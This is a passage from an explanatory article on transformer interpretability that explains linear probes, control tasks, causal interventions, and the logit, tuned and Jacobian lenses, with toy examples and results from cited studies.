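# Where words and grammar can be read linearly across the layers of a transformer

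## The residual stream and what it means to decode a feature from it

A language model turns text into numbers, transforms those numbers in many steps, and ends with a probability for every possible next word. Interpretability is the study of what happens in between. One of its simplest methods is to take the numbers at some intermediate step, multiply them by a matrix, and check whether the result predicts a fact about the text, such as which word is at a given position or whether a verb is in the past tense. When a matrix and at most one added constant vector are enough, researchers say the fact can be read linearly.

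### From tokens to scores

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up each token's vector in an embedding matrix, which holds one vector per vocabulary item. These vectors have hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

A stack of layers then changes the vectors. Each layer usually contains an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. The attention block moves information between positions. For each token, it computes weights over the tokens in the sequence (in most current models, only that token and earlier ones) and sums transformed copies of their vectors, scaled by those weights. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to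 every entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

Neither block overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there. Sakajo, Hudi and colleagues (2026), in *StructLens*, write the update for a whole layer in one line:

h(l+1) = h(l) + block(h(l))

Here h(l) is the vector after layer l, and "block" means the next layer's attention and MLP together. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) set out this picture in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. In most current models, each block normalises its input to a standard size but doesn't rescale the stream itself. After the last layer, one more normalisation and the unembedding matrix turn the vector into a score for every vocabulary item, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities.

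Applying the update repeatedly gives the form that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field:

h(L) = h(0) + the sum, over layers 1 to L, of (attention output + MLP output)

So a 32-layer model ends with the original embedding plus 64 added vectors. What a block adds stays in the sum until a later block cancels it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this. A word's identity enters the sum with h(0), so there is reason to expect it to stay readable for many layers, though it might fade if later blocks cancel it.

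### A sum of outputs is not a linear function of the input

A linear map multiplies a vector by a fixed matrix, f(x) = Wx. Doubling the input doubles the output, and the output for a sum of two inputs is the sum of their outputs. An affine map also adds a constant vector, f(x) = Wx + b. The difference is mostly one of notation, since appending a constant entry of 1 to x makes b one more column of W.

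Elhage and colleagues wrote that the residual stream "has a deeply linear structure", a phrase that is easy to read too broadly. John Hewitt, in the note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, asks what the stream is linear with respect to. It is a sum of block outputs, each with weight 1, but each output depends on the stream through nonlinear functions. Normalisation to length one, for example, sends both (3, 4) and (6, 8) to (0.6, 0.8), whereas a linear map would make the second result twice the first. The ReLU, a common nonlinear function in MLPs, sets negative numbers to zero. Its outputs for 1 and −1 are 1 and 0, which add to 1, but its output for 1 + (−1) is 0. Attention weights also depend on the vectors they mix.

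Adding a vector v to the stream at one layer does not shift the vector at a later layer by v, or by some simple function of v, as it would if the stream were linear in a useful sense. Every block after the change receives a different input and responds nonlinearly. The "sum of outputs" formula alone tells us very little, because, as Hewitt's note points out, an ordinary network with no residual connections also satisfies it if the latest layer has weight 1 and all earlier layers have weight 0.

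Some of this disagreement is about what "linear" means. Elhage and colleagues used "linear structure" to mean that blocks begin and end with matrix multiplications, and that no coordinate axis of the stream is special, so information can lie along any direction. They set normalisation aside as an affine map "up to a constant scalar", but the scalar changes with the input. The only transformer whose scores are a linear function of the embedding is one with no layers, where unembedding directly follows embedding, and it can learn only which token tends to follow which. In every other transformer, if a matrix recovers some feature at layer 20, that is an empirical fact about the trained model rather than something the architecture guarantees. The same applies to lenses, the maps that turn an intermediate vector into scores over the vocabulary.

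### Linear probes and the ridge solution

A linear probe is a linear or affine classifier that a researcher trains to predict a label from the vectors of one layer, while the model stays frozen. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used such classifiers on image networks and compared them to thermometers placed at many depths. Early layer-by-layer studies of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, reported a rough order, with word forms in the lower layers, syntax in the middle and meaning near the top. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, cite a later re-examination which found that depth alone does not fully explain the pattern.

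Many probes need iterative training. The ridge probe has a solution in one step, which is part of its appeal when there are dozens of layers to test:

W = (X'X + λI)^-1 X'Y

X has one row per example word and one column per entry of the residual vector. Y has one row per example and one column per class, with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The mark ' means the transpose, which swaps rows and columns, and ^-1 means the matrix inverse. X'X measures how the entries of the vectors vary together, and X'Y measures how each entry varies with each class. I is the identity matrix, and λ is a positive number that the researcher picks. For a new vector x, the product xW gives one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. Subtracting the average from X and Y beforehand makes the map affine.

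The role of λ is easiest to see one direction at a time. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, rotate the vectors so that their coordinates are uncorrelated, and show that the probe's weight on each coordinate is then

weight = covariance with the label / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples. Without λ, a coordinate that hardly varies has a denominator near zero, so a small accidental covariance can receive an enormous weight. The penalty puts a floor under the denominator.

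### Four words in two dimensions

Li and Subramani motivate their study with the words "walk", "walked", "jump" and "jumped". "Walk" and "walked" share a lexeme, the dictionary word behind both forms. "Walked" and "jumped" share an inflection, the past tense. Does a model group these words by meaning or by grammar? Suppose, for illustration, that the residual vector had only two entries, x1 and x2, with these values:

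| Word | Vector (x1, x2) | Tense score (x1 − x2)/2 | Lexeme score (x1 + x2)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| walk | (0, 2) | −1 | +1 |
| walked | (2, 0) | +1 | +1 |
| jump | (−2, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| jumped | (0, −2) | +1 | −1 |

Neither entry alone is enough to identify a word's tense or lexeme. For example, x1 is 0 for both "walk" and "jumped", which differ in both respects. In this imaginary model, the direction (1, −1) separates the tenses perfectly, and the perpendicular direction (1, 1) separates the lexemes.

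The ridge formula finds these directions. Two classes need only one column of labels, say +1 for past and −1 for present. Here X'X is 8 times the identity and X'Y is (4, −4), so W = (4, −4)/(8 + λ). At λ = 0, W is (½, −½), which gives the tense score in the table. At λ = 8, every score halves but keeps its sign, so the classification does not change.

A better test is to leave one word out of the fit. If we fit the probe at λ = 0 on only "walk", "walked" and "jump", the weights are again (½, −½). This probe scores "jumped" at +1, correctly classifying it as past tense.

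If a label puts "walk" and "jumped" in one class and "walked" and "jump" in the other, X'Y is zero, so every weight is zero whatever λ is. Each class occupies two diagonally opposite corners of a square, so no straight line separates them. The four vectors are still different, so a lookup table or a suitable nonlinear probe would get every label right.

### Why accuracy alone misleads

Belinkov (2021), in the review *Probing Classifiers*, asks whether a hypothetical score of 87.8 is high or low. That depends on what a guess would have scored. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, trained linear probes on BERT for several grammatical properties. Their probe for named entities (people, places and so on) reached 93.5%, but always answering with the most common label gives 86.1%. Their probe for a word's syntactic role reached only 76.0%, but this is a much more impressive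 result because always guessing the most common of the 41 classes gives just 11.4%.

Word frequency also distorts a probe's accuracy. Common words fill both the training and the test data, so a probe can score well overall while failing on rare forms, where Li and Subramani found most of their probes' errors. Telling apart many lexemes is harder than telling apart a few inflections, so a gap between those two accuracies may reflect only the number of classes. Even untrained layers can raise a probe's accuracy. On handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that passing the images through layers with random weights cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%.

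A classifier can also score well by memorising its training words. There are 16 ways to assign two labels to the four words above, and an affine classifier in the plane can reproduce 14 of them, all except the two that give opposite corners the same label. Perfect accuracy on those four words would therefore show almost nothing about tense if the classifier had also been trained on them. Memorisation is even easier with real residual vectors, which have far more dimensions. Testing on new sentences does not solve the problem, because the same words appear again.

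Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* by training each probe a second time on meaningless labels. Their main case was part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags. For the control task, they gave each word form a random tag, drawn according to the tag frequencies in the real data, and used that tag at every occurrence regardless of context. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising the word and memorising its tag, so it can only guess for word forms absent from its training data. Selectivity is accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on the control task.

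They ran the test on ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks, and on a version whose context-mixing layers had random weights:

| Probe and representation | Real tags (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, ELMo layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear, untrained layers | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

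The four rows have nearly the same accuracy. The control task shows that the MLP probe could have got most of its score by memorising, and that even the linear probe memorises a good deal. It also complicates the comparison of layers. Accuracy on real tags is slightly higher at layer 1, but word identity is also easier to recover there, and knowing the word makes its part of speech much easier to predict. Hewitt and Liang suggest that this may explain layer 1's small lead, rather than a better representation of grammar.

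Selectivity has weaknesses too. Belinkov notes that control tasks suit labels on single words, and that it is less clear how to build one for a property of a whole sentence. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.5% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real task. It was the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this to the assumption that a representation cannot contain random labels. That explanation seems right, because a control label is a function of word identity, which the vector may well encode. Lexeme labels have the same problem, since a word's lexeme also follows almost entirely from its form. A lexeme probe can therefore have low selectivity even when the vector identifies the word perfectly.

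### Present, decodable, used

Three claims are easy to confuse: that a vector contains information about a feature, that a linear probe can decode the feature, and that the model uses it.

Information about a feature is present if any function, however complicated, could recover the feature better than chance. This is a weak condition. Alain and Bengio give the example of a photograph of a lion whose file is printed as hexadecimal code. The printout contains all the information in the photograph, but a person could not easily recognize the lion from it. Processing cannot add information about the input, a result known as the data processing inequality, but it can make information easier to read. In ResNet-50, an image network, the error of Alain and Bengio's probes fell from 94% after the first residual block to 31% after the last. In a transformer, the inequality applies to the vectors of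 all positions taken together, so a single token's vector can still gain information from other tokens through attention.

Linear decodability is a stronger claim, made relative to a stated baseline that a linear probe must beat on held-out examples. It still doesn't show whether the model uses the feature. If every later block in the four-word model took only x1 + x2 as input, a probe would read tense with perfect accuracy even though tense would affect nothing.

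Testing whether a model uses a feature requires an intervention. Elazar and colleagues trained a linear probe on BERT's final vectors, projected out the directions it relied on, and repeated this with new probes until none did better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase 85.1% of the time, against a baseline of 59.3%, yet erasing that information barely changed word-prediction accuracy, from 94.0% to 94.2%. Erasing coarse part of speech cut accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 89.7%. This difference is good evidence that BERT uses part of speech to predict words.

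The largest drops in accuracy are harder to interpret. For syntactic roles, accuracy fell to 7.1%, but the procedure had removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random dimensions also lowered it to 12.3%. Null results need careful interpretation too. Elazar and colleagues suspect that earlier layers may already have used phrase boundaries, and Barez and colleagues note that a model can hold a second copy of the erased information.

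Whether a probe finds a direction the model uses also depends on how the probe is fitted. Emneby and colleagues probed Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model from Meta, for the birth years of named people. They then copied the component along the probe's direction from one person's vector into another's and checked whether the model's predicted decade of birth changed. With no ridge penalty (λ = 0), the probe fitted its data best, but the error after the swap was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A ridge probe with λ = 10,000 fitted worse but cut the error to 7.1, close to the 6.4 of a direction trained directly on the outcome of such swaps. However, they chose this λ by its effect on the model, so ridge regression by itself does not guarantee a direction that the model uses. In Llama, the unpenalised probe did poorly on held-out data, but in a small transformer trained on artificial sequences, it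 generalised well and still had no effect.

The gaps are larger for more abstract features. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe for truthfulness in Google's Gemma-2-9B and split the model's vectors into thousands of simpler components. Of the 100 components that the probe weighted most, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Removing components high on both lists flipped 13 to 27% of answers. Removing the same number that were high only on the probe's list flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that relations between categories and their members were linearly decodable in all four models it tested, but in Qwen3 14B the decoded directions only weakly affected the model's word predictions.

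Barez and colleagues say that probes can properly be used to compare layers, but not to claim that the model relies on a feature. They also say that low accuracy does not show that a feature is absent, since the probe may be too weak to find it.

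## The logit lens and the tuned lens

A linear probe can only find the feature its labels describe, so a researcher has to decide in advance what to look for. A lens instead unembeds an intermediate residual vector much as the model unembeds its final one, which gives a ranked list of words for every layer and token position without any labels.

### The model's last step, applied early

The logit lens is the simplest version. ("Logits" is the usual name for the scores that go into softmax.) It has four steps:

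1. Take the residual vector h(l) at one token position.
2. Apply the model's final normalisation.
3. Multiply by the unembedding matrix U.
4. Apply softmax.

In one line:

logit lens(h(l)) = softmax(U norm(h(l)))

After the last layer, these steps give exactly the model's own output. The method needs no training.

In *interpreting GPT*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2020) tried this on the largest GPT-2, a model with 48 layers, 1,600 entries per vector and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, using part of the GPT-3 paper's abstract as the test text. (A commenter later pointed to a paper on BERT that had used essentially the same technique a few months earlier.) In the earliest layers, the top-ranked tokens were sometimes nonsense. Later layers ranked words of a suitable part of speech or register highest, and then better candidates, with the distribution often close to the final one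 long before the last layer. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", for example, the early top candidate was "oreceptor", and later layers changed it to the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the early top candidate was "million", although the model finally predicted a comma and the real text had "billion".

nostalgebraist had expected the early layers to look like the input token and the late layers like the output. Instead, the input token dropped out of the top ranks after the very first layer. It did not vanish altogether, since it often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands out of 50,000, and the rare word "plasma" kept a much better one. When a later sentence repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word reached the top of the lens only in the last few layers. The model must have carried the information up to that point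 in some form that the lens does not show. The post itself warns that the lens reveals only part of what is in the vectors.

### Treating the remaining layers as if they did nothing

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the computation that remains after layer l as

scores = U norm(h(l) + everything the later blocks add)

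The logit lens sets the second term to zero, which replaces all remaining layers with the identity map. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), this assumes that a concept at layer l already lies along the direction it will have at the output.

*interpreting GPT* gives two reasons why the logit lens works as well as it does. Blocks only add to the stream, so a direction tends to keep its meaning unless training changes it. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, also favours many small changes over a few big ones. But neither is a guarantee, because a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute exactly the same output, and the logit lens would then produce gibberish.

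An imaginary model with a two-word vocabulary shows two ways the logit lens can go wrong. Let the first entry of the vector be the score for "yes" and the second the score for "no", and ignore normalisation. Suppose the later layers add (4, 0) to every vector. An input at (0, 3) ends at (4, 3), so the model gives "yes" a probability of 73%. The logit lens leaves out the added (4, 0), so it gives "no" a probability of 95%. Adding (4, 0) before applying the lens corrects this error for every input.

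Suppose the later layers swap the two entries instead. The vector (0, 3) becomes (3, 0), which means "yes", and (3, 0) becomes (0, 3), which means "no". The logit lens gets both wrong. Adding a constant vector cannot correct both, but multiplying by a matrix that swaps the entries can.

Real models have both problems. Belrose and colleagues compared how the entries of the residual vector vary together at different layers of Pythia 12B, an open model from EleutherAI. The patterns were less similar the farther apart the layers were. Two coordinates also gained so much variance at layer 4 that they dominated the comparison, but the drift remained after the researchers removed them.

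How much this matters depends on the model. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, even a version of the logit lens that kept the last layer intact gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top-ranked token was often the input token itself in more than half the layers, the opposite of what nostalgebraist saw in GPT-2. So a word's high rank at layer 10 can mean different things in different models.

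The logit lens is also biased, in the sense that it systematically gives some words more probability than the model does. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's distributions over many texts, did the same for the model's final distributions, and measured the gap with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p, q) = sum over all words w of p(w) log(p(w)/q(w))

Here p is the model's distribution and q is the lens's. The divergence is zero when they are identical. It was around 4 to 5 bits in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, but only 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, although the second model is 75 times larger. With a bias this large, part of the apparent change from layer to layer is the bias shrinking.

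### One translator per layer

The tuned lens corrects the vector before unembedding it:

tuned lens(h(l)) = logit lens(A h(l) + b)

Each layer has its own matrix A and constant vector b, which together form that layer's translator. In the yes/no example, b would supply the missing (4, 0) and A would do the swap. Some papers write the translator as a correction added to h(l), which is equivalent.

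To train the translators, Belrose and colleagues froze the model, ran it on ordinary text, and adjusted A and b to minimise the average KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's. Every translator started as the identity map, so the tuned lens was identical to the logit lens before training. Training ran for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, about 65 million tokens, and took less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

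The tuned lens uses the model's own unembedding matrix, which leaves fewer values to train. For the largest GPT-2, the trained matrix A has about 2.6 million entries per layer, whereas a new unembedding matrix would have 80 million. Belrose and colleagues found that training a new unembedding took considerably longer and often gave worse predictions.

They tested the method on GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT, BLOOM, Pythia and GPT-NeoX-20B, and compared the lenses by perplexity, which measures how poorly a distribution predicts the actual next token. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens in every comparison. On BLOOM 560M, its perplexity was lower whether or not both lenses kept the model's last layer. The tuned lens also had much smaller bias on GPT-Neo-2.7B.

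A translator trained for one layer usually works at nearby layers too, with a modest loss in performance. The loss is larger when the two layers' patterns of variation are less similar (the rank correlation between similarity and loss was −0.78). Translators also still work after some further training of the model. Belrose and colleagues used translators from LLaMA 13B, a base model, on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from it. Compared with translators trained on Vicuna itself, the LLaMA translators raised the KL divergence by at most 0.3 bits per byte on general text and made no significant difference on conversations.

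One of their applications also tests whether the layer-by-layer predictions are meaningful. For each question, they compared the layer after which the top prediction stopped changing with how late in training Pythia 12B had settled on its answer. The two correlated positively on all 11 reported tasks with the tuned lens. With the logit lens, the correlation was weaker on eight of them and negative on two. For QQP, which tests whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens.

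### Does the model use the same directions as the lens?

A translator could match the model's output by relying on directions that the model ignores, as some of the probes described above did. Belrose and colleagues tested for this with a procedure they named causal basis extraction. It searches for the direction in the residual stream at a given layer whose removal changes the lens's output the most. They removed a direction by setting the component along it to its average over the dataset, again measuring the change by KL divergence. The search then repeats, each time among directions perpendicular to all those already found. They then removed each direction from the model's own vectors at that layer, ran the remaining layers, and measured how much the model's output changed.

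At layer 18 of 24 in Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's effect on the lens and its effect on the model was 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens but little on the model. The reverse happened to some extent, since even the directions that hardly affected the lens changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits.

A second test checked whether the lens's output and the model's output change in the same way. In Pythia 160M, the researchers took the ten most influential directions at each layer and replaced the vector's components along them with those from an unrelated text. The resulting changes in the two outputs agreed more at later layers, and at every layer they agreed somewhat more for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

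These results are good evidence against spurious directions, but weaker evidence about which layer forms the prediction. A direction at layer 18 can strongly affect the model's output because the prediction is already there, or because later layers compute the prediction from it. Causal basis extraction gives a high score in both cases.

### A forming prediction, not a description of the current word

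Both lenses show predictions for the next token. At the word "walked" in "She walked", a good lens shows candidates such as "to" and "away". Neither lens is designed to show "past tense", or even "walked".

In the four-word model from the previous section, "walk" was (0, 2) and "walked" was (2, 0). Suppose the unembedding matrix uses only the sum x1 + x2, which is 2 for both words. Normalisation does not separate them either, because the two vectors have the same length. The logit lens therefore gives them identical scores for every vocabulary item, although x1 − x2 still separates their tenses. A tuned lens could learn to use x1 − x2, but only as far as tense helps predict the model's final output. Even then, tense would appear as a shift towards words like "yesterday" rather than as a label.

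*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gap in real models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.2 and Phi families. Lad and colleagues trained linear probes to judge whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Probe accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then fell. But the logit lens's predictions were still spread over many tokens in the middle layers, and began to narrow only around the midpoint. Lad and colleagues conclude that the models build features of meaning before using them for prediction. Some of the early spread could come from failures of the logit lens, though the probe result doesn't depend on the lens.

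*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports that a past-tense sentence moved a linear tense probe by six standard deviations in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yet the word "past" stayed far down the ranking of the paper's Jacobian lens, a related method based on derivatives. So when a feature doesn't show up in a lens, that is very weak evidence that it is absent from the vector.

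### Can a translator run ahead of the model?

The main objection to the tuned lens is that a trained map might compute something the model has not computed yet. Belrose and colleagues reply that their training target prevents a version of this, because the maps, which they call translators, "are not incentivized to learn extra information" beyond what the model has learned. Suppose the next word in a text is "Paris" and the model gives it a probability of 30%. Training a probe on the text itself would push its probability for "Paris" as high as possible, even if that meant using information the model never uses, whereas training a tuned lens pushes it only towards 30%.

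Training a translator to match the model's final distribution addresses the worry that it will learn information the whole model lacks, but not the worry that it will learn to do the work of later layers. The final distribution includes the work of every layer, so training rewards a translator at layer 10 for predicting what the layers above it will do. An affine map is too simple to reproduce most of that work, but it can still predict the result wherever an early signal is linearly related to it.

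Gurnee and colleagues found this in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one prompt, the model had to identify Mars to reach the answer "red". The logit lens gave only fragments in roughly the first 58% of the model's depth, then showed "Mars" followed by "red" in the upper layers. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the depth onward, with "Mars" at lower ranks in some layers. The researchers then assembled six sets of prompts in which the model had to work out a known intermediate concept that was neither in the prompt nor the next token. The tuned lens recovered fewer of these concepts than the logit lens did, and almost none in the two sets where the next token was a full stop or a line break. However, of the three lenses they compared, the tuned lens predicted the model's output most closely at every depth, which is what it was trained to do.

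Barez and colleagues similarly conclude in their survey that both lenses mainly show what a model is likely to predict rather than what it is computing, and that the learned translators may hide intermediate steps.

Gurnee and colleagues also found that the translators' matrix A was effectively the identity in the first third of Sonnet 4.5. When they removed the constant b, the tuned lens gave nearly the same output as the logit lens, so its advantage at those depths came almost entirely from adding the same vector to every input.

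In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied published tuned lenses to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens were among the ten most frequent tokens in English Wikipedia, compared with 33% of the model's final predictions. Later layers replaced about 80% of these early top-ranked tokens. They conclude that models start with statistical guesses and refine them using context.

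But a lens with no useful information about the input would behave in much the same way. The single distribution with the lowest average KL divergence from the model's outputs is the average of those outputs, and very common words have the highest probabilities in that average. The "statistical guess" might therefore come from the translator rather than the model.

Gupta and colleagues did consider whether the lens was responsible, and offer three arguments that it was not:

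- If training favoured common words, they should dominate at every layer, but they dominate only early on. This fits the model's guessing, but it also fits a translator that falls back on the average where the vector tells it little.
- The tuned lens gives each word about the same average probability at intermediate layers as the model does at the end. A lens that ignored its input and always returned the average would pass this test perfectly.
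- They retrained the lens for Pythia-6.9B with the contribution of the word "the" cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common top-ranked token in early layers. This is the strongest of the three, though it covers only one word.

Gurnee and colleagues removed b from the lens for Sonnet 4.5, but nobody in these studies did the same for the Pythia or Llama lenses. That would be a fairly direct way to settle the question, and without it some related results are hard to interpret. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, when the model's final prediction was a determiner such as "the", it first became the tuned lens's top prediction around layer 5, while nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20. A lens that defaults to common words would get many determiners right in early layers even without any information from the model.

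Gupta and colleagues have better evidence for the middle layers, because they checked the lens against an intervention. They took the residual vector from a question with the answers "positive" and "negative", and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice question with the options A to D. The model still answered with a letter after an early insertion, but switched to "positive" or "negative" after a late one. The tuned lens estimate of where this switch happens is the first layer at which the valid options fill the top ranks. This estimate matched the intervention in GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B, but failed in Llama3-8B, where the invalid answer "neutral" stayed among the top candidates.

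### Which lens to use on newer models

Researchers still train tuned lenses in much the same way. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) uses the 2023 recipe, including the same number of steps and tokens, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B-it and Qwen3-8B. The logit lens also remains in use. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) chooses it because a map trained to match the final prediction "may lose the signal of interest". In that study, the signal was the language in which a code model represents a concept midway through its layers.

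Comparisons on recent open models are mixed. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) swapped one lens for the other on 100 held-out prompts and found no sign that the choice much affected its results, though it used only one random seed for this check. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested a restricted tuned lens that can stretch and shift each coordinate but cannot rotate the vector. The restricted lens put the right answer in the top ten slightly less often than the logit lens on four Llama and Mistral models and on the instruction-tuned Gemma-2, with no significant difference on the base Gemma-2. This is weak evidence against the full tuned lens, because its main addition to the logit lens is a matrix that can mix coordinates.

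*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) trained full tuned lenses on 100 million tokens. On geography questions in Gemma-2-2B, the paper's score for linear readability at layer 22 rose from 0.260 with the logit lens to 0.698 with the tuned lens. The score at Gemma's last layer did not improve. In a Qwen model, the tuned lens raised the last layer's score from 0.002 to 0.576. The 0.002 is puzzling, because after the last layer the logit lens should reproduce the model's output.

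The same paper then used both lenses to choose a layer for steering, which means adding a vector to the residual stream to push the model towards some output. Steering works much better at some layers than at others. For each of five kinds of task in Gemma-2-2B, the paper picked the layer where each lens had its highest score. This gave the best steering layer, or came close, in four of the five tasks with the logit lens, but only in geography with the tuned lens. For analogies, the logit lens scored highest at layer 24, which was the best layer for steering, while the tuned lens scored highest at layer 21, where steering achieved just 8% of the best result. The paper attributes this to the steering vector reaching the output through the model's own normalisation and unembedding, with no translator in between.

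## The Jacobian lens

The tuned lens often shows the model's answer before the steps that lead to it, because it is trained to match that answer. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues proposed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a matrix that isn't trained to match it. The J-lens measures how a small change to an intermediate residual vector would change the model's final vectors, averaged over many texts.

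### From a derivative to a list of words

A Jacobian is the matrix of partial derivatives of a function's outputs with respect to its inputs. Here the input is the vector h(l) at position t, and the output is the final residual vector h(L) at the same position or a later one, t'. Row i, column j of the matrix gives the change in entry i of the final vector per unit of change in entry j of h(l), for a very small change. The J-lens averages these matrices:

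J(l) = average, over prompts, positions t and positions t' ≥ t, of ∂h(L, t') / ∂h(l, t)

The result is one square matrix per layer. To read a vector, we multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's own last steps:

J-lens(h(l)) = softmax(U norm(J(l) h(l)))

If J(l) is the identity matrix, the formula becomes softmax(U norm(h(l))), which is the logit lens. The identity is a sensible first guess because blocks only add to the stream. At a single position, the derivative of the final vector is the identity plus the derivative of everything the later blocks add, and the logit lens keeps only the identity. The identity part is large. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* reports that an untrained Olmo model's lens had a cosine similarity of 0.509 with the fully trained model's. Subtracting the identity's contribution reduced the similarity to 0.008.

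Suppose the later layers of the two-word model from the previous section swap the two entries of every vector. The Jacobian is then the matrix that swaps them, so the J-lens reads "yes" and "no" correctly where the logit lens gets both wrong. If the later layers instead add (4, 0) to every vector, the Jacobian is the identity, because the derivative of a constant is zero. The J-lens then gives the same wrong reading as the logit lens, while a tuned lens could learn the missing constant.

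Computing J(l) takes one forward pass per prompt and one backward pass for each entry of the final vector, usually in batches. Each backward pass gives the derivatives for all layers and positions. The published pseudocode and *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), which applies the lens to the Mamba family of recurrent models, both sum over later positions instead of averaging. With prompts of 128 tokens, the sum is 64.5 times the average over all pairs of positions, but the final normalisation removes this factor. The order of the other steps does matter. *REVEAL* (2026) points out that averaging the derivatives of the word scores would give a different lens, because the derivative of the normalisation depends on the context.

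### How much averaging does the lens need?

A Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general tendency to output a concept with its use of that concept in that particular text. For example, a direction for "Mars" might raise the score of "red" in a question about colours and of "rover" in an article about spacecraft, while raising "Mars" slightly in both. Averaging the two Jacobians leaves the effect on "Mars" unchanged and halves the other two. Averaging over many texts shrinks the effects specific to any one of them towards zero.

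Gurnee and colleagues averaged the Jacobian over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from text similar to pretraining data. A lens averaged over ten sequences still beat the logit and tuned lenses at finding intermediate concepts. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, calls even the one-prompt lens "pretty respectable". One reason is probably that a single sequence of 128 tokens contains 8,256 pairs of source and target positions, so even the one-prompt lens averages over many contexts. In Olmo, two lenses fitted on separate sets of 25 prompts had a similarity of 0.987. Averaging therefore matters a great deal, but most uses need fewer than a thousand prompts.

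The other choices made little difference in Sonnet 4.5. Stopping at the second-to-last layer, the default there, found slightly more intermediate concepts. Holding the attention weights fixed while taking derivatives gave the lens's directions somewhat more influence on the model's output. The choice of target positions may matter more. According to the review, lenses that use only t' = t score only slightly above the logit lens, so most of the J-lens's measured advantage comes from effects on later words.

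### What appears at which depth

Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to evaluate 3² − 2 silently while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They then applied the J-lens to the vectors at the fragment "ook" in "crookedly". It showed "arithmetic" and "math" first, then "nine", then "seven". In the last few layers it switched to "edly", the fragment the model was about to write.

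They found the same order in general: noise in roughly the first third of the layers, then concepts, then the imminent output. On a scale where 0 is the first layer and 100 the last, the middle band runs from about 38 to 92. They located its edges with several measurements:

| Measurement | First third | Middle band | Last layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the model's next token | Near zero | Rises slowly | Jumps |
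| How sharply the scores peak on a few words | Near zero | High | Falls |
| Persistence of the top word across nearby positions | Near chance | High | Falls towards chance |
| Share of dimensions that the lens's word directions occupy | Small | Large | Rises again |

All four come from the lens itself, so the noisy band might reflect a defect of the lens rather than an absence of readable concepts. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this and offer one test that does not use the lens. They replaced a country's name in a sentence with a mixture of two countries' embeddings, in varying proportions. In early layers, the residual vector moved smoothly between the two pure cases as the proportions changed. From about layer 38 onward, it stayed close to one or the other and switched abruptly at a threshold. This is decent evidence that something changes in the model at that depth, but a model can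 resolve an ambiguity at layer 38 and still have readable words in earlier layers.

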